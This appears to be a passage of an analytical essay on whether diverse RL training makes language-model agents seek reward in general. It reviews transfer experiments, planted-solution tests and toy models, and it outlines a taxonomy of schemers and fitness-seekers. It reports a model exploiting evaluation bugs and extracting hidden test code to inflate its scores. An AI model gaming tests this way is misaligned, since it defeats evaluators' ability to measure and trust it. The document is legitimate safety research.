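Changing the whole environment is a harder test than rewording a task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

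The smaller models gained about 51 points on average in the environment they trained in, and the larger ones gained about 41. In the other environments, they gained an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively. Some transfer had an obvious source. Training the larger model on search questions raised its WebShop score from 28.59 to 47.07, because both environments reward short, well-chosen search queries.

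Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect, lowering the larger model's WebShop score to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the agent had come to depend on these lists to act properly. This looks like a habit tied to the interface. A tester who only paraphrased BabyAI's text would have missed it.

The five environments differ in background knowledge, observations, available actions and feedback, so we can't tell from the averages which difference prevented transfer. Weak transfer is also only weak evidence against a success drive, because an agent might be trying to succeed in a new environment without knowing which commands work there. How the agent responds to failure is more informative. In one case that Xi and colleagues describe, an agent trained on household chores kept issuing nearly identical searches and getting the same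 results until it failed. An agent trained on search questions also failed at first, but it made its queries more specific and recovered.

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning in one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld), after a warm-up on example runs from three of them. Each agent's success rate fell in every environment where it had received no reinforcement learning. They then repeated the training in three of the environments, adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the runs. In a household task, for example, the text might mention that the wall is blue. This change was cosmetic, because the task, the actions and the reward stayed the same.

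The added text reduced the losses. For agents trained in WebShop, success rose from 17.0% to 25.8% in ALFWorld, from 9.0% to 11.8% in Sokoban, and from 13.8% to 15.5% in SciWorld. Across the three training environments, seven of nine such results improved, but eight of the nine were still below the starting model's score. Cosmetic variety can therefore help an agent outside the environment it trained in, though here it mostly preserved abilities the model already had. The experiment did not test what the agents were aiming at, and it does not rule out the theory that diverse training produces agents that seek reward in general.

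### Agents that ignored the answer

A more direct test for a success drive is to offer the agent an unexpected route to success. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In two, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In the third, AppWorld, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers recorded how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or ran the file or called the command.

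| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover the models gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A. The Terminal-Bench result is especially surprising because the prompt told agents to investigate every file they found. Without that instruction and the accompanying advice to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%.

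Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents left the solutions alone because they suspected a trap. They had a language model classify the written reasoning of two agents in runs where the agent saw a solution and didn't use it. The classifier found no suspicion in any of these runs. In 50% to nearly 100% of them, depending on the agent and the benchmark, the reasoning never mentioned the solution. In most of the others, the agent mentioned it and moved on. Written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model, so this evidence is useful but not conclusive.

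The agents could use the solutions. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. A reminder to reflect, given when an agent found a solution, raised use from 37% to 53%. These results serve the same purpose as checking that an agent can reach a moved coin.

The researchers also ran what was in effect a reskinning test. On SWE-Bench, they renamed the file from "SOLUTION.sh" to a name marking it as the solution to this specific task, to be read first. Use of the file fell from 8.4% to 7.0%. On Terminal-Bench, calling it "README.md" made almost no difference. The agent behaved consistently across file names, but mostly by failing to use the answer.

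Changing the available tools had a larger effect. When gpt-oss-120b had a file editor as well as the command line, its use of the planted solutions on SWE-Bench fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing instead of looking around. They trace this habit to pretraining, because the same thing happened with a model whose fine-tuning had never included the editor. The result would fit well with a habit triggered by the presence of a tool.

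How a success-driven agent would act depends on what it counts as success. If it wanted to pass the benchmark's check by any means, it would at least open the file, which takes one command. If it wanted to do the work honestly, it might refuse to use the file, but it would probably notice it and give a reason. Ignoring the file without comment fits neither agent well, so the results are evidence against a strong drive of either sort in these models. They do not rule out a weaker drive in an agent that often fails to notice what would help it, and the effect of the reminder suggests that failing to notice was part of the problem.

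### A model that went looking for the answer

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported very different behaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as its new flagship (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). METR was trying to measure the model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

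METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

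Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which Sol cheated. It was about 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. A tester who scores agents on success alone could similarly misjudge an agent's goal, by treating a run that solved the task the same as a run that stole the answer.

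Revealing a hidden test suite is a literal way of finding out what counts as success. We would therefore expect Sol's behaviour from an agent with a unified success drive that takes success to mean passing the check. But we would also expect it from an agent with broadened heuristics, if coding tasks with hidden tests had rewarded a habit of looking for the tests. OpenAI has not published a training record that would settle this. To use invented figures, suppose that an agent with such a drive would cheat in this way 80% of the time and an agent with such habits 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio would be 2, which would raise a 30% chance of a drive to 46%.

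METR's evaluation had other limits as a test of goals. It covered software tasks, so it cannot detect a disposition that is active in other kinds of work. METR was testing capability rather than alignment, and it believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

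The two studies don't contradict each other. Engländer and colleagues did not test Sol, and their agents could open the planted file without breaking into anything, whereas METR's examples involved protected information. Different models, prompts and tasks could each account for part of the contrast. The results are a reason not to treat "language-model agents" as one population with one pass rate, because a rate measured on gpt-oss-120b may be badly wrong for Sol.

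### Moving the goal in words

A tester can combine these methods by changing what counts as success and leaving evidence of the change where the agent will see it. Suppose an agent is asked to write a weekly report, and the request does not mention language. Its folder contains a log in which a reviewer rejected the last five English reports and accepted one in French. An agent that looks for what counts as success should notice the pattern and either write in French or ask about it.

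The log should record results rather than give an order, since an agent could obey a note that said "write in French" just from a habit of following instructions. A control group should get the same task without the log. Few agents would choose French by accident, so a switch would be good evidence that the agent had used the log. A third group should get a prompt that points to the log, to check that the agent can draw the right conclusion once it pays attention.

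One switch could still come from a habit of copying accepted examples, so the tester should repeat the test with different kinds of work and different criteria. Some cases should be ones where copying the accepted example would fail. For instance, the log might show that the reviewer accepts only reports that differ in format from the previous one. The tester should also vary the available tools, because adding a file editor changed what Engländer and colleagues' agents did.

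## Whether wide randomization can itself produce a general goal

Besides helping heuristics pass a reskinning test, varied training may make a unified success drive more likely. An agent that has to earn reward in thousands of different situations would need many separate habits, whereas a single disposition to work out what earns reward would serve in all of them. If training favours that disposition, wide randomization produces the goal the tester is looking for.

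### Why training might favour one goal

According to the *behavioral selection model*, reinforcement learning favours whatever motivations lead to rewarded behaviour. If a kind of reasoning tends to come before high-scoring attempts, training makes that reasoning more common.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses this model to describe which motivations could earn close to the maximum reward. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to being selected by training. A *schemer* has some further goal and seeks selection as a means to it. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce the right behaviour. All three score about equally well, so reward alone does not determine which one emerges. A single goal may have an advantage because it applies in every environment, so training always reinforces it,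 whereas training reinforces a habit specific to one game only in that game.

The rival view is that reward only shapes context-dependent habits. An agent can learn actions that earn reward without representing reward. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post that argues for a link between diversity and reward-seeking, accepts that this is possible even after unlimited training. In the extreme case, the agent would memorise a table of good actions for every training environment.

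The two views are partly compatible, since the behavioral selection model allows for kludges. They differ mainly on how easily training finds a general goal and how well narrow habits carry over to new settings. What a model ends up learning can also depend heavily on the strategies it tries first, according to *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*.

There is some evidence of reward-seeking in language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested two training checkpoints related to OpenAI's o3 model. The checkpoints reasoned openly about how a grader would score them in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. The tests were designed to bring out reward-seeking, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The paper also cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing a model's internal representation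 of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that thinking about the grader had helped the model score well. None of this shows that varied training caused the reward-seeking.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of when diversity would matter. It sorts every attempt at a task into one of two kinds, according to whether the AI reasons about getting reward. The expected reward is then

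R = p·s + (1 − p)·l

where p is the share of attempts with reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward on those attempts, and l is the average reward on the rest. The post calls l the *local skill*, because it comes from habits that may not carry over to other environments. The difference s − l is the *skill gap*.

All three quantities stay between 0 and 1, so the model writes each as an S-shaped function of an unbounded number. If we call those numbers z, x and y, gradient ascent on R changes them at the rates

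dz/dt = a_p · p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = a_s · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = a_l · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The constants a_p, a_s and a_l set how fast each quantity can be learned. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common whenever it earns more than the alternative, though only slowly while it is still rare. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the AI uses it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reward-seeking starts in 1% of attempts and earns 0.6, the other attempts earn 0.4, and all three constants are 1. At first, y rises about 120 times as fast as z. The local skill soon passes 0.6, and from then on training favors the habits over reward-seeking, even though the habits earned less at the start.

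Adding environments can change this through *transfer*. If training in one environment has a fraction c of its effect in each of the others, then N environments multiply the learning speed by 1 + (N − 1)c. Suppose c is 0.5 for reward-seeking reasoning and its skill, and 0 for the local skill. Solving the equations numerically gives roughly these results.

| Different environments | Speed-up for reward-seeking | Speed-up for local skill | Attempts with reward-seeking after long training |
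|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | About 1% or fewer |
| 100 | 50.5 | 1 | Under 2% |
| 200 | 100.5 | 1 | Nearly all |

With enough diversity, reward-seeking therefore wins out over local skills if it transfers better and either already earns more or improves fast enough to catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. In the example, starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would raise the number needed about tenfold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in simulations of up to 10,000 distinct environments.

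The author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic: that reward-seeking is a single quantity, that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, that transfer from different environments adds up linearly, and that getting better at a task by habit does nothing for the reward-seeking skill. Relaxing the last assumption would probably help reward-seeking, because a reward-seeker could use the habits too.

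One commenter on the post wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If one general strategy replaces many local skills that are hard to learn, it should prevail however rare it was at first. But if reward-seeking depends on those local skills anyway, then reward-seeking may not be worth learning.

Another commenter pointed out that arithmetic also generalises well, though it is not reward-seeking. This seems to me the more serious problem for the argument from diversity. Varied tasks favour anything that transfers, including careful reading and checking one's work, so an agent could learn very general skills without acquiring a general goal.

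### What reskins add

*Physics of RL* doesn't discuss reskins (environments that differ only in appearance), so the following is an inference from its assumptions. A habit learned in one reskin works almost unchanged in another, as long as the agent can make out both pictures. The transfer fraction c is then close to 1 for both the local skill and reward-seeking.

With 200 reskins of one game and c equal to 1 throughout, every learning speed rises 200-fold. The relative speeds are the same as with a single environment, so the agent again learns habits rather than a general goal. Adding reskins has the same effect as training for longer on the original game.

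This holds even when transfer is imperfect. If c is 0.95 for the local skill and 1 for reward-seeking, reward-seeking gains a relative speed-up of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, however many reskins the developer adds. In the example, reward-seeking needed a relative speed-up of between 50 and 100. Reskins could provide that only if the local skill transferred less than 2% as well as reward-seeking did.

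Adding reskins to a set of different tasks also doesn't increase the advantage of reward-seeking over the local skill. With 10 different tasks and 100 reskins of each, reward-seeking speeds up by a factor of 550 and the local skill by a factor of 100. The ratio is 5.5, the same as for the 10 tasks without reskins. With 1,000 different tasks, the ratio would be 500.5.

Real narrow skills do not always transfer this well. Rewording barely affected the tool-using models in AgentRobustBench, which is close to the assumption, but Lee and colleagues' ordinary CoinRun agent failed most of the time on new backgrounds. But an agent looking for the coin might have failed too, and the outcome depends on the difference between the two transfer fractions.

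Reskins might also encourage reward-seeking in a way that the equations leave out. For example, strange wording could make a language model suspect that it is being tested and start thinking about the grader, which would raise p directly.

What a training run varied affects the probability of a drive that an evaluator starts with before a test. If the run varied only appearance, there is little reason to raise that probability from 30% to 60%. Varying the tasks and their conditions for success might justify raising it, although nobody has measured by how much.

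### When a change of appearance breaks narrow skills

Some changes of appearance are so drastic that habits become useless. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues created thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the images by a random matrix, which mixes all the pixels, and shuffled the labels, so that a 3 might be labelled 7. The network was given a series of labelled examples and had to label the next image.

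When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them. With more tasks, it learned to recognise which familiar task it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks, a large enough network learned to work out new tasks from the examples. After training on digits alone, it correctly labelled pictures of clothing 62% of the time once it had seen 99 examples, compared with 10% for guessing.

Scrambling the images counts as a cosmetic change, because a random square matrix can almost always be inverted and the scrambled image therefore keeps all the information, but shuffling the labels changes the right answer. With both changes, no fixed rule for mapping images to labels would work on a new task, so c for a narrow skill was close to zero, whereas recolouring a game is far less disruptive.

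Kirsch and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that randomization can turn memorised responses into something general. But their network gained the ability to learn from examples, much as OpenAI's robot hand gained the ability to infer the size of its cube. The experiment does not show that the network wanted to label images correctly.

### What a robust agent must know

Wide randomization could also support a general goal by forcing the agent to learn what causes reward. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does well under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model describes which variables influence which others and how strongly, so it can predict the effects of intervening on them.

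An agent's behaviour can reveal this knowledge. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, without seeing the weather. Carrying it earns 1 in the rain and −1 on a dry day, and leaving it at home earns 0. An experimenter makes it rain on a fraction q of days, leaves the weather alone on the rest, and tells the agent what q is. If the agent starts carrying the umbrella once q passes 0.375, we can work out the natural chance of rain, r, that its behaviour implies. Carrying breaks even when the total chance of rain is one half, so 0.375 + 0.625r = 0.5, and r is 0.2.

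Richens and Everitt's proof uses the same idea. The proof works by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's best decision changes, then using them to recover the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility, the score the agent is meant to maximise. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

The theorem requires *local interventions* on every environment variable, separately and in mixtures. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. Richens and Everitt also exclude tasks where one policy is best under every distribution, because an agent could adapt to them without learning anything about its environment.

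Repainting CoinRun closely resembles the case the theorem excludes. The best policy stays the same, so no repainting should change the agent's decision. Moving the coin independently of the end wall would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

The 2024 theorem also does not cover most reinforcement learning, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that influence its utility. That assumption holds for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which doesn't change the weather, but fails when a character jumps and changes its own position. Richens and Everitt expected that the result could be extended, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

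Another extension does cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of up to n steps, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. From its choices alone, an observer can estimate the probability P of any transition between states to within

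√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

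### Knowing what causes reward is different from wanting it

These theorems assume an agent that already does well by some standard. Richens and Everitt assume a known, fixed utility function, and Richens and colleagues give the agent each goal as an input, so neither agent has to find out what counts as success. Richens and colleagues also caution that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

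Two agents could have the same perfect causal model of CoinRun, including the fact that touching the coin produces reward, and one could use it to reach the coin while the other used it to reach the wall. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to find good policies for *any* utility that depends on the model's variables.

Knowing what causes reward could still make a drive to seek it more likely, because an agent with that knowledge would probably be better at seeking reward. In the toy model, this means a higher s at the start. This is a reasonable argument for expecting general goals from training that varies the causes of reward, but not from training that varies only the scenery.

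An agent's behaviour after a shift can be hard to predict even if we know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Its patients then also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two internal causal models fit everything the AI did before that change, but after it one favours the first treatment and the other favours the second. When an agent fails after a shift, the cause may therefore be a mistaken belief about the environment rather than a different goal.

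### Several kinds of drive

Even if wide randomization produces a single general motivation, that motivation may not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research argues that the usual reasons for expecting a reward-seeker apply equally to other fitness-seekers, which would behave like a reward-seeker in much of training but differently elsewhere.

A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current run of a task. A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants only the reward that training will credit to its current action. When the developer gives one reward at the end of each run, as is usual for language models, the two behave identically. They can behave differently when actions earn separate rewards.

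The goal of a *deployment influence seeker* is to be the system people end up using, and it would give up reward to achieve this. A schemer may look the same from outside, but it seeks influence as a means to some long-term goal. Redwood Research suggests that training may remove the schemer's extra reasoning about that goal, since it doesn't improve the score, and turn the schemer into an influence seeker.

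All of these agents would have reason to pass a reskinning test. Redwood Research proposes telling some of them apart with *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own training process inside an isolated container. An idealised reward-on-the-episode seeker would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence seeker would decline because accepting could stop the developers from deploying it. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and training against bad results could teach it not to believe such offers.

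Real motivations are likely to be mixtures, as Redwood Research acknowledges. A general motivation could also be a good one, such as wanting to do what the user intended. The hypothesis that randomization produces a unified drive is therefore incomplete without a description of what the drive is for.

### Measurements that would test each side

*Physics of RL* proposes testing its model on small language models, where researchers can control the quantities that matter. They would choose tasks on which reasoning about reward helps, and fine-tune a model to reason this way often enough for training to affect it. After reinforcement learning on one task, they would measure how well the reasoning about reward, the skill at that reasoning and the local skill each transfer to tasks not used in training. If local skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does, the main argument for diversity fails.

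The next step would be to train on larger sets of tasks and see whether reward-seeking takes over from a lower starting share. A group trained on reskins would test the inference about appearance. One model could train on 10 tasks, another on the same 10 with 100 reskins each, and a third on 1,000 different tasks, all with the same total training. If reskins only broaden habits, reward-seeking should take over from about the same starting share in the first two models and from a much lower one in the third. If the share is also much lower in the second, cosmetic variety is helping to produce reward-seeking.

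The two-by-two design in CoinRun already includes such a test in the group trained with varied scenery and a fixed coin. But it only tests for a local goal, collecting coins.

Researchers could also look for a shared cause inside the agent. They could suppress a model's representation of the grader, as in the Anthropic work, and measure how much reward it loses on each of many unrelated tasks. A model with a single drive should lose reward on most of them, including tasks with new conditions for success, whereas a model with a collection of habits should lose reward only where the habit had come to involve that representation. To rule out general damage to the model's abilities, they would need to suppress an unrelated representation of similar strength and compare the losses.
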